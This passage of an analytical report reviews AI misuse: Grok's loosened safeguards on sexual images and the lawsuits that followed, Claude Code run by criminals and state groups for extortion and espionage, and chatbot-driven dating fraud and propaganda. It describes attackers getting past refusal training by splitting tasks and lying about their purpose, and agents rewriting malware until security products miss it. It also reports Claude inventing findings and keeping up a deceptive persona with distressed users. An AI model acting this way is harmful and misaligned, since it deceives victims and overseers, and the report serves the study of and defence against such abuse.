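Siddiqui and colleagues give the most detailed account of what happened inside the company. They say that after Musk left his government post in May 2025 he pushed to make Grok more popular, and that xAI loosened its controls on sexual material as part of this effort. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, as well as people familiar with Musk's thinking. Some spoke anonymously because they feared professional retaliation. The evidence behind each claim varies:

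| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Staff who shaped Grok's answers received a waiver about exposure to sexual and disturbing content | A copy of the waiver, confirmed by two former employees |
| Grok's "companion" characters had instructions to hold users' attention with emotional and sexual prompts | Source code that the Post verified |
| Musk promoted a new measure of success, the seconds that users spent talking to Grok | Two unnamed people |
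| xAI first told reviewers to skip sexual material, then dropped that rule by summer 2025 | Three unnamed people for the old rule, two for the change |
| X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images | Two unnamed people |
| The AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, against dozens at rivals | Two unnamed people |
| Grok complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone | One unnamed person's estimate |

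The documents show that xAI was deliberately building sexual products and expected its staff to handle the material. They don't show that anyone decided to let users undress strangers in images. The claims that someone made that decision, and that warnings were ignored, rest on people whose names and motives readers can't check. Later accounts add less confirmation than they seem to. For example, Vergnolle cites internal documents for the size of the safety team but links to the Post's investigation, which attributes the figure to two people. The Associated Press story *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the lawsuits Virginia and Oregon filed in November 2026 also draw heavily on news coverage.

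The public record supports the claim that Grok was behind its competitors. It had stayed dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps, and Musk complained that the large companies were colluding against it. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards "to push its lagging product". The state also cites Grok's published instructions, which included "assume good intent" and placed few restrictions on sexual content. It argues that most large developers had designed their products to prevent such sexualised images. If so, xAI could have copied its rivals' safeguards.

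All this fits the first prediction, but not quite for the reason in the race model, which is that precautions take time. xAI seems to have had enough time. It had introduced a "spicy mode" for sexual content in August 2025, and once the outcry began it needed only two weeks to block the most obvious abuse on X. Its looser rules were a selling point, since the company had marketed Grok from the outset as willing to answer questions that most other AI systems reject. This is closer to the scenario in *GT-HarmBench* in which risky customers go to the developer with looser safeguards.

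Siddiqui and colleagues report that Grok's average daily downloads from January 1 to 19 were 72% higher than over the same days in December, and that the app climbed into Apple's top ten. X's head of product said on January 6 that the network had just recorded its highest engagement ever. Neither figure measures how many people came for the sexual images, and some may have come because of the news coverage or a new version of the model. Still, an executive watching these numbers would have seen little commercial reason to act quickly.

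The main alternative explanation for Grok's loose rules is Musk's own preferences. He has long presented Grok as an edgy, uncensored answer to "woke" rivals, and might have wanted loose rules even if Grok had led the market. The safety team may also have been small because xAI was a young company with other priorities. Competition for users is a likely cause, given the staff accounts, but its effect can't be separated from that of Musk's preferences. No published document shows anyone at xAI removing a particular safeguard because of a particular rival.

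Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed questions. Musk had said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that the company immediately fixes any bug that hackers find. His denial covers only nudity, while many of the complaints concerned underwear, swimwear and sexual poses. In November 2026 SpaceXSI said that it had "acted promptly" and that the people responsible had broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). Some users did circumvent them, but SpaceDaily reported that during the flood an ordinary one-line request, which circumvents nothing, often worked.

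### Investigations and lawsuits

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok in January. Legal processes have been slower and have produced few decisions so far. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block the site. On October 14 it narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had discovered that some accounts without an age check could reach pornography on X, and X then fixed the flaw. Ofcom dropped that part of the case for now without making a finding, and said the flaw wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. It promised another update before the end of the year.

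Ofcom's case concerns X as a social network, not xAI as a developer. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom determined in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation. *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, by the law firm Katten, explains that the UK's Online Safety Act treats an AI-made image shared on a social network like any other post, but does not cover some chatbots that interact with only one user at a time. Grok's app and website, where the abuse was hardest to stop, are therefore also harder for Ofcom to regulate.

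The European Commission opened its own investigation of X in late January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The investigation was still open in early December. Vergnolle, who has studied X's three annual risk reports, says that none mentions Grok and that one rates the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that X had to assess it. If the Commission agrees, leaving Grok out of the reports would itself be a failure to assess risk, and the Commission won't need to prove what anyone at xAI intended.

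French police searched X's Paris office on February 3 in a criminal investigation that covers sexualised deepfakes and several other alleged offences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning in April. In May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, X and xAI under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

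California's attorney general followed the investigation with a letter on January 16 ordering xAI to stop creating and distributing the images. The letter relied partly on a deepfake pornography law that was two weeks old, according to The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026). Most of the later government lawsuits use consumer protection law instead. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), filed in March, and the lawsuits Virginia and Oregon filed in November argue that the companies misled the public about how safe their products were. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. This approach avoids the harder question of whether a developer is responsible for an image that a user requested, but a company that openly advertised its lack of safeguards might be more difficult to sue.

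Individuals have sued too. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI over sexualised pictures of herself, according to Dodds in *Inside Grok’s pivot to porn*. Vergnolle also mentions a lawsuit accusing the company of training Grok on child abuse material. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026) reported that xAI sued a 67-year-old user in Texas in July, accusing him of using Grok to sexualise images of adults and children. That lawsuit is consistent with the company's position that malicious users are to blame.

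When SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public, it estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic. Such an estimate gives managers a reason to improve safeguards, but it came months after the feature had brought in new users.

### The European ban on nudification tools

On December 2, 2026, a European Union ban began to apply to AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026). Unlike the UK's case against X, the ban applies directly to whoever provides the AI system. It also covers systems that weren't built for undressing people. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026)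 explains that a provider may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, against these images. In the formal model, the ban penalises a developer for loose safeguards regardless of what its rivals do.

The ban, as Faisal describes it, covers realistic depictions of a person's intimate parts or of the person in sexually explicit activity. Many of Grok's January images showed women in bikinis or underwear, and a court could decide that some of these fall outside the ban, however humiliating they were.

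Enforcement has barely begun. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026) reported that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had yet to enforce the Digital Services Act against X. The ban does fill a gap, because small undressing sites do not have to write the risk reports that very large platforms must submit to the Commission. Users are also likely to move to such sites if Grok's safeguards improve, and the sites' operators may be much harder to find and fine than SpaceX.

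## Coding agents used for extortion and espionage

Before 2025, hackers who used AI models mostly asked for help with tasks such as understanding an unfamiliar system or fixing a faulty program, and still carried out the attacks themselves. Coding agents changed this because they can write and run software on their own. Programmers give them jobs that would otherwise take hours or days, and attackers now do the same.

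Most of the named cases involve Claude because they come from Anthropic's reports, not necessarily because Claude is easier to misuse than its rivals.

### Extortion through Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal stole data and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin not to publish it.

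Claude Code searched the internet for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal break in and disguised malicious software as ordinary programs. It also sorted the stolen records, used the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand, and wrote each victim a tailored ransom note. The criminal gave it standing instructions with preferred methods and a cover story.

It is less clear who made the decisions. In August, Anthropic said Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions". In November, when it compared this case with a newer one, it said people had been "very much in the loop". Both could be true if Claude proposed each step and the criminal approved it, but the word "autonomous" doesn't seem to have a fixed meaning in these reports.

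Anthropic says it discovered the campaign in June 2025. It banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity, so it presumably had no such classifier when the campaign started.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a more automated operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002 (for "generative threat group", its term for people it catches abusing AI). According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

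The attackers built a system that split each intrusion into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude Code. A person chose the target. Claude then mapped the target's computers, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code and reported back. Once a person approved the attack, Claude broke in, collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted what it found by its value to an intelligence service. People also decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Anthropic estimated that each intrusion needed perhaps four to six such decisions. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

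Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the attackers lied about who they were and what the work was for, and Claude received each task without the context that would have revealed its purpose. Refusal training is weak against this because a model can respond only to the information in front of it. Account monitoring can detect the pattern across many requests. It eventually did, but by then the attackers had already gained access to some of the networks.

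Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them. Its report gives no start date for the campaign, so it does not show how long the attackers went unnoticed.

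The best-known figure from the case is Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The estimate is based on the number, speed and pattern of requests, which measure activity rather than importance. The campaign couldn't have gone ahead without four to six human decisions, even though they were a tiny fraction of the thousands of requests.

Several outside security researchers doubted the account when it appeared. Anthropic had named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other investigators could have looked for in their own records. It had also overstated the attack's speed, and the day after publication it corrected "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

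### Four operations in 2026

Anthropic's report of September 2026 includes technical traces and describes several operations in which Claude carried out much of the attack. People still generally chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them.

| Operation | What the model did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Researched targets, ran phishing campaigns, worked inside networks, sorted stolen data, rebuilt malware | Whom to target, and how to refine the agents' instructions |
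| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Searched for exposed passwords and keys, explored victims' systems, wrote tools, copied data in bulk | General goals, and how to make money from the data |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking exploit researchers | Looked for new software flaws, wrote and tested attack code, scanned foreign government networks, collected documents | What to research, how to use the results, and when to take over an intrusion |
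| GTG-50029, a lone hacktivist | Scouted targets, reviewed code, built attack tools and a search engine for stolen data | Which political groups to attack, and what to publish |

**GTG-20006** targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments associate with Russian intelligence. GTG-20006 was particularly interested in drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

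GTG-20006's most important innovation was having agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrite it until they no longer did. Security products recognise malware by features that investigators have seen before, so attackers used to lose time whenever investigators identified a new one. Anthropic concludes that a capable attacker could now change its tools faster than defenders can learn to recognise them, "at least in theory".

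**GTG-50014** is Anthropic's label for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it. One French-speaking member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and, through it, took data from about 200 of its customers. The attacker also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another intrusion, the attackers used one stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

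The victims included an airline whose systems held tens of millions of passenger records. The attackers stole over a terabyte of a technology provider's data, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force a ransom payment. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies that the attacker was also extorting.

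**GTG-10007** included two undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group's agents examined security products and network equipment around the clock, suggested possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on copies of the product. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. Another 13 agents collected documents on a schedule without supervision, including public US military material. People were more involved in the work inside victims' networks, which concentrated on organisations in China.

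**GTG-50029**, a lone French-speaking hacktivist, attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases, including details of party donors and members. With Claude's help, the hacktivist developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and it worked on at least four sites. The hacktivist then combined the stolen data with tens of millions of records from other breaches to create a dark-web service where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

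More automated attacks weren't always more harmful. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions. Automation mainly reduces the work an attack takes, so criminals can go after victims who previously weren't worth the effort.

### Detection, new safeguards and competition

The time to restriction is not very informative for these cases, because Anthropic banned the known accounts before it told the public about them. A more useful measure would be how long the attackers had before they lost access, but only scattered figures are available. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's stolen access key for about three weeks, and GTG-50029 ran for a month on stolen keys.

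Anthropic discovered the extortion campaign in June 2025 and had started building a tailored classifier by August. After the espionage campaign, it improved its cyber classifiers and began testing ways to detect autonomous attacks early. By June 2026 it had added real-time blocking of clearly prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware, to its most capable models. It had also begun sending riskier requests that could serve either attack or defence through a programme that verifies defenders. Misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models still continued into the summer. Each ban stopped particular accounts, but safeguards against the general method took up to a year to build.

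Anthropic seems to have reacted to abuse that it could have foreseen, though competition was not necessarily the reason. No published document or staff account shows it weakening or delaying a safeguard on Claude Code because of a rival. Anthropic publicly justified continuing to release models that could do this by saying that defenders need the same abilities, and it had used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage campaign. A company with no competitors could give the same justification, as could one defending a launch it had already decided on for commercial reasons.

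The cases also bear on the prediction that abuse moves to the least guarded model that is capable enough. Attackers used several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described Chinese-language users who wrote phishing emails with ChatGPT and looked into automating more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. GTG-50029 had agents check findings from different models. But some attackers used stolen keys to keep working with Claude. Either they thought weaker models couldn't do the job, or they used the stolen keys because they were free and helped hide who they were.

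### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic deliberately chose unusual cases to name. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives a broader picture by analysing 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations.

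They then scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up ratings for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Adding them let the researchers give a high score to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. A high score therefore means that a case is worrying, whether or not an attack succeeded.

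The main results were:

- The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.
- 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware.
- Only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. These accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall.
- 80% misused Claude Code.
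- The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year.

Most of these people were still using Claude to prepare attacks rather than carry them out, but the mix was changing. Tool development fell by 12% between the two halves and phishing by 8.6%. Searching for accounts inside a network and automated data theft, which attackers usually do after getting in, rose by 8.9% and 6.2%.

The rise in risk scores is harder to interpret. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. The scores also draw on Anthropic's classifiers, which the company was improving during the year, so the same behaviour might have scored higher in February 2026 than in April 2025. The researchers included only accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail. They conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but percentages within a selected group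 don't measure that number.

The study is more convincing on what distinguishes the worst cases. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 although it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out because its system let Claude chain those techniques together. An account's technical skill also correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of its score, so a defender who worries only about expert hackers would miss many dangerous accounts.

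### Google's reports

Google's threat intelligence group has a wider view than Anthropic because it sees misuse of Gemini and also investigates break-ins at other organisations, whichever model the attackers used. Its reports record a fairly quick change over one year.

In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malware in active use that could draw on an AI model to change its behaviour while running. In February 2026, Google (2026) still described mainly productivity gains in research, phishing and malware development, along with some early experiments.

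The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, that Google believed someone had developed with AI. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems, and it let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check. Criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

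Google doesn't think the criminals used Gemini, so it had no conversations to read. It inferred that a model was involved from the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity rating. These are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. The flaw was an exception the programmer had written that contradicted the login rule. Google argues that language models are good at noticing such contradictions, whereas conventional scanners look for crashes and other technical errors. This makes it more likely that a model found the flaw, but doesn't prove it.

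The same report describes a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test attacks on them. It also covers an Android program that sent Gemini a description of the victim's screen and carried out the taps and swipes it returned. Still, attackers, like other users, most often used AI to look things up and fix problems.

By September, the emphasis had moved to agents. A criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems, set up a group of AI agents there, and built and launched a large password-stealing operation in under six hours, according to CyberInsider. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", as quoted in ITPro's *Google cyber researchers warn hackers are ramping up automated attacks*. The six-hour case is stronger evidence than Hultquist's statement, which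 is an assumption about all threat actors from an analyst who sees only some of them. Google said it had disabled accounts and other assets behind several of the campaigns in the report, SecurityBrief US reported.

*Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026) reports Google's finding, announced in November, that attackers now have agents continuously study software updates, work out which flaw each update fixes, and build an attack on it. These attacks threaten anyone who hasn't yet installed the update, and faster attackers leave less time to install it. Google says this work happens without human involvement, but it defines the current threat level, "Stage 5", as AI models carrying out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator. The announcement also promoted Google's own AI security product, so its claim about autonomous attacks deserves less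 weight than the cases.

### JadePuffer

On July 1, 2026, the security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first ransomware operation that a language model had run from start to finish. Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Sysdig named the operator JadePuffer, according to Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER*.

The agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. It collected passwords, moved to a production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration items and destroyed the originals. When a login failed, it corrected its approach in 31 seconds. CybelAngel's *JADEPUFFER* reports these figures and says that no human issued a command.

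That last claim is too strong. In Expel's *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (2026), the analyst Aaron Walton points out that a person still directed the model, and apparently not a very skilled one. The operation saved no decryption keys and provided no Bitcoin address for the ransom, so the victim couldn't have recovered the data by paying. The attack failed as extortion, but it did destroy data. The description of *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an August episode of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast with two Sysdig researchers, called the operation "one of the first" of its kind and mentioned "the direction of a threat actor".

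*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) accepts it as the first documented ransomware operation that a model performed entirely. This is reasonable if "performed" refers to the technical steps, but a person still had to want the attack and start the agent.

### Speed or new abilities?

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to disagree about how much AI added to attackers' abilities. In August, Anthropic said that people with few technical skills were using AI for work that would once have taken years of training, such as developing ransomware. In October, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models gave attackers new tactics or "novel offensive capabilities". It had banned Russian-, Korean- and Chinese-language users who were writing malware or phishing emails. ChatGPT had refused their openly malicious requests, so they mostly asked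 for harmless-looking pieces of code. OpenAI thought one Chinese-language group had only become somewhat more efficient at work it was already doing.

The two companies disagree less than it seems, partly because they were describing different products. OpenAI's users got code and text from a chatbot and used them elsewhere, while Anthropic's had an agent working inside victims' networks. The companies also tested for uplift differently. For some of its cases, OpenAI asked whether users could have got the same help from public sources. Anthropic asks how much a model adds to an attack's speed, scale and depth, which is usually more relevant to the victims. If a model lets one person do the work of ten using free hacking tools, it provides a large uplift by Anthropic's test but no new capability by OpenAI's.

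Evidence since then shows that agents can carry out most of the technical work of an intrusion. Google and Sysdig found examples independently of Anthropic, which makes Anthropic's November 2025 account much more believable. Their findings don't confirm the figure of 80% to 90%, which remains Anthropic's own estimate.

It is also well established that coding agents speed up attacks. Some intrusions took two or three hours, and the campaign that Google investigated took six, which leaves defenders little time to respond.

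Attackers have gained new abilities in one sense, because some, such as GTG-10007 and GTG-50029, have found previously unknown flaws with a model's help. OpenAI's conclusion of October 2025 therefore no longer holds for attackers in general. But attackers mostly use such flaws in familiar kinds of attack. Anthropic says that none of the 2026 operations it reported relied on an entirely novel technique, and Hultquist said in November that attackers weren't using "groundbreaking methods", according to Mancini. Happe and colleagues reviewed the abuse reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and likewise found that attackers mainly work faster and rarely produce novel attacks.

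The hardest thing to establish is how much a model helps a particular person. The lone hacktivist is the best example of a large uplift, but nobody knows what he or she could have done without Claude. Controlled tests avoid part of this problem because researchers can change the model and keep everything else the same. Happe and colleagues report that cochise, an automated tool for testing network security, improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that appeared from around November 2025. This test compared newer models with older ones, so it does not measure how much a model helps a criminal who would otherwise have none. But it suggests that conclusions about uplift from before those models appeared, including OpenAI's, were based on much weaker tools than attackers can use now.

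## Fraud and influence campaigns run with chatbots

Fraudsters and propagandists need less technical skill than hackers but far more writing, often in languages they don't speak. Chatbots produce that writing cheaply. Most of it looks harmless, such as a flirtatious message, a translation or an article about a mining deal, so refusal training protects less against these uses than against requests for malicious software.

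### A dating service made mostly of bots

In April 2026 a China-based studio was running more than 20 dating apps for American users and advertising the service as fully human. According to Anthropic, which labels the operation GTG-15001, about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas run by Claude. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, or nearly 170,000 a day. Matching that volume would take about 175 people, each typing a message every 30 seconds for eight hours every day.

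The studio made its money by keeping people talking. Matches and messages used up a user's allowance, and the user bought more with in-app coins. Several models and a group of paid workers shared the work:

| Who or what | Job |
|---|---|
| Claude | Held the personas' conversations and helped build the apps |
| A small model from another company | Suggested replies for the paid workers, scored faces for attractiveness, checked photos and voices |
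| An image-editing model | Made profile pictures |
| Paid workers | Made live video calls and followed users on social media |
| The studio's own software | Invented likes and visitors, played recorded video, kept track of users who had become suspicious |

The workers' main job was to make the apps seem genuine, since a video call with a real person gave users good reason to believe the other profiles were real too. Even the workers wrote little themselves. When a user matched with one, the small model proposed three replies and the worker tapped one of them. The studio paid workers for each message, call and follow.

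Claude had access only to its own conversations, not to the advertising or the payments. Before each conversation it received standing instructions from the studio, as it does from any business that builds on it, and these resembled the instructions for an ordinary companion app. Such apps are legal and popular, and their users know that they are talking to a machine. The studio's users didn't know, because the advertising had misled them. The same exchange could have been entertainment on one app and fraud on another. The companies behind the other models saw even less, since a request for a profile picture or a short reply doesn't show who will be deceived by it.

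Missing context only partly excuses Claude's behaviour. The instructions told the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. Anthropic also found a small number of conversations in which Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character anyway, including some with users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Even without knowing how the studio made money, Claude could see that a person in distress should not be left believing in an invented partner.

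Anthropic banned the accounts, most of which came through resellers, and passed information to Apple, Google and the other AI companies involved. It gives no estimate of how much the users paid.

### Two scams from Cambodia

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two operations that very likely came from Cambodia, where Chinese-led criminal groups run large scam centres. The report divides a typical scam into a "ping" (making first contact), a "zing" (stirring a strong emotion that makes the target easier to manipulate) and a "sting" (taking the money).

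The first operation, which OpenAI named Date Bait, advertised a high-end dating and escort service to Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write the adverts and paid social networks to show them to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist then sent the men to Telegram, where human operators took over with ChatGPT's help. A "mentor" pressed each target to complete a series of increasingly expensive tasks, such as paying a hotel deposit. The scammers finished by demanding an invented fee, which they called the "kill". In one letter, they asked for 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at recent exchange rates it is closer to $1,200.

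The scammers also used ChatGPT to run their office. They had it translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and write daily reports that listed each victim with an estimated final payment. One user asked it for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

The second operation, False Witness, targeted people whom other criminals had already defrauded. The scammers posed as at least six law firms that could recover lost money, and as the FBI's complaint centre. They promised to charge nothing until the victim had the money back, then asked for a 15% "service fee" or a deposit upfront. They used ChatGPT mostly for translation, including requests to reply in American English or in the style of a lawyer. They also used OpenAI's models to produce fake attorney registration records and a New York State Bar Association membership card for a lawyer who doesn't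 exist. A translation request could be innocent, but a fake membership card is much easier to recognise as a forgery, so it seems reasonable to expect the models to refuse to make one.

OpenAI thinks Date Bait was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Its main evidence is what the scammers typed, and it could not check their figures independently. Scam centre staff have reasons to exaggerate to their supervisors. The company also concludes that how a scam reaches its targets matters a good deal, however much AI the scammers use. Much of Date Bait's reach seems to have come from paid adverts.

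### What AI-assisted fraud costs

The best official figures come from the FBI, which collects complaints from victims of internet crime. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes that earlier editions didn't give losses for AI-related scams, so the figures can't yet show a trend.

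| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All reported losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Fake business emails, such as payment orders from a "boss" | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1.0% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| All internet crime | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |

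The FBI labels a complaint "AI-related" when the information in it contains a reference to AI, and nobody has to establish that the criminal used a model. This leaves out victims who never knew AI was involved. A man who spent $300 on one of the GTG-15001 apps probably thinks he just had no luck dating, and may not complain at all. The label can also include fraud committed without AI. Someone who lost money to a fake scheme advertised as "AI trading" would presumably count, even if the criminals wrote every word themselves.

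Victims linked $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment fraud to AI. The FBI argues that the gap shows many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may be right, but the gap could also exist because most investment fraudsters used little AI.

The FBI reports just over $5 million in losses from voice cloning in "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative who urgently needs money. This is surprisingly small for a crime that gets so much attention. The figure is also uncertain, because frightened victims can't easily tell a cloned voice from a stranger sobbing on a bad line, a trick much older than AI. Criminals also clone voices to order payments from companies and to get through job interviews, but the FBI doesn't separate those losses from the rest.

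The Consumer Federation of America estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This is about seven times the FBI's figure. The federation's $148 billion estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total, so it seems to have applied one multiplier to both. The higher AI figure therefore reflects how often crimes go unreported and adds no new information about AI. Estimates of this kind can also far exceed reported losses. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) puts reported losses from all scams at $15.9 billion and cites estimates of more than $500 billion a year.

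### Seventy news sites with hardly any readers

Influence campaigns produce text on a similar scale, but they need the public to notice it. One such campaign, GTG-54002, mostly failed to attract attention. Anthropic traced it to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, which used one Claude account to fill about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, aimed at readers on six continents.

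Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch. It rewrote others from real journalists' stories, adding a political slant to suit a particular country and sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. Software then published the articles under the names of made-up journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts posted comments and shared links.

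The network had no consistent politics, which suggests that it worked for whoever was paying. Anthropic could not confirm who the customers were. The best clue is the network's coverage of the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about it within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region. The network carried 318 articles about the Congo, most of them favourable to its government. Those 318 articles made up less than 4% of the output, but most of the fake personas following the network's X accounts in the first few weeks had some tie to the country.

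Most of the articles drew little visible response from real people. Anthropic says this is because it disrupted the network before it could build an audience. That explanation is only partly convincing, because most of the fake accounts dated from June and July 2025 and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December onwards, so the network had at least four months to find readers. But the agency wrote the articles partly to raise the sites' positions in search results, which takes time, so the network might have done better later. The agency may also not have cared, since an agency can charge a client for articles and accounts whether or not anyone reads them.

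### A radio station in Bangui

A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic reached far more people with far less material. The operator supplied Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcasts on FM from the capital, Bangui. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group Wagner, found that Wagner had created and funded the station in 2017. A tip from the project led Anthropic to the operator's account, which the company labels GTG-04001.

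The operator chose the topics and talking points, which praised Russia and the country's government and attacked France and the opposition. Claude turned them into scripts, briefings and posts that read like the work of a local journalist. The station broadcast the material daily, and Telegram channels and local news outlets repeated it. The operators also got it onto the national broadcaster by trading places on a Russian training course for foreign journalists in exchange for airtime.

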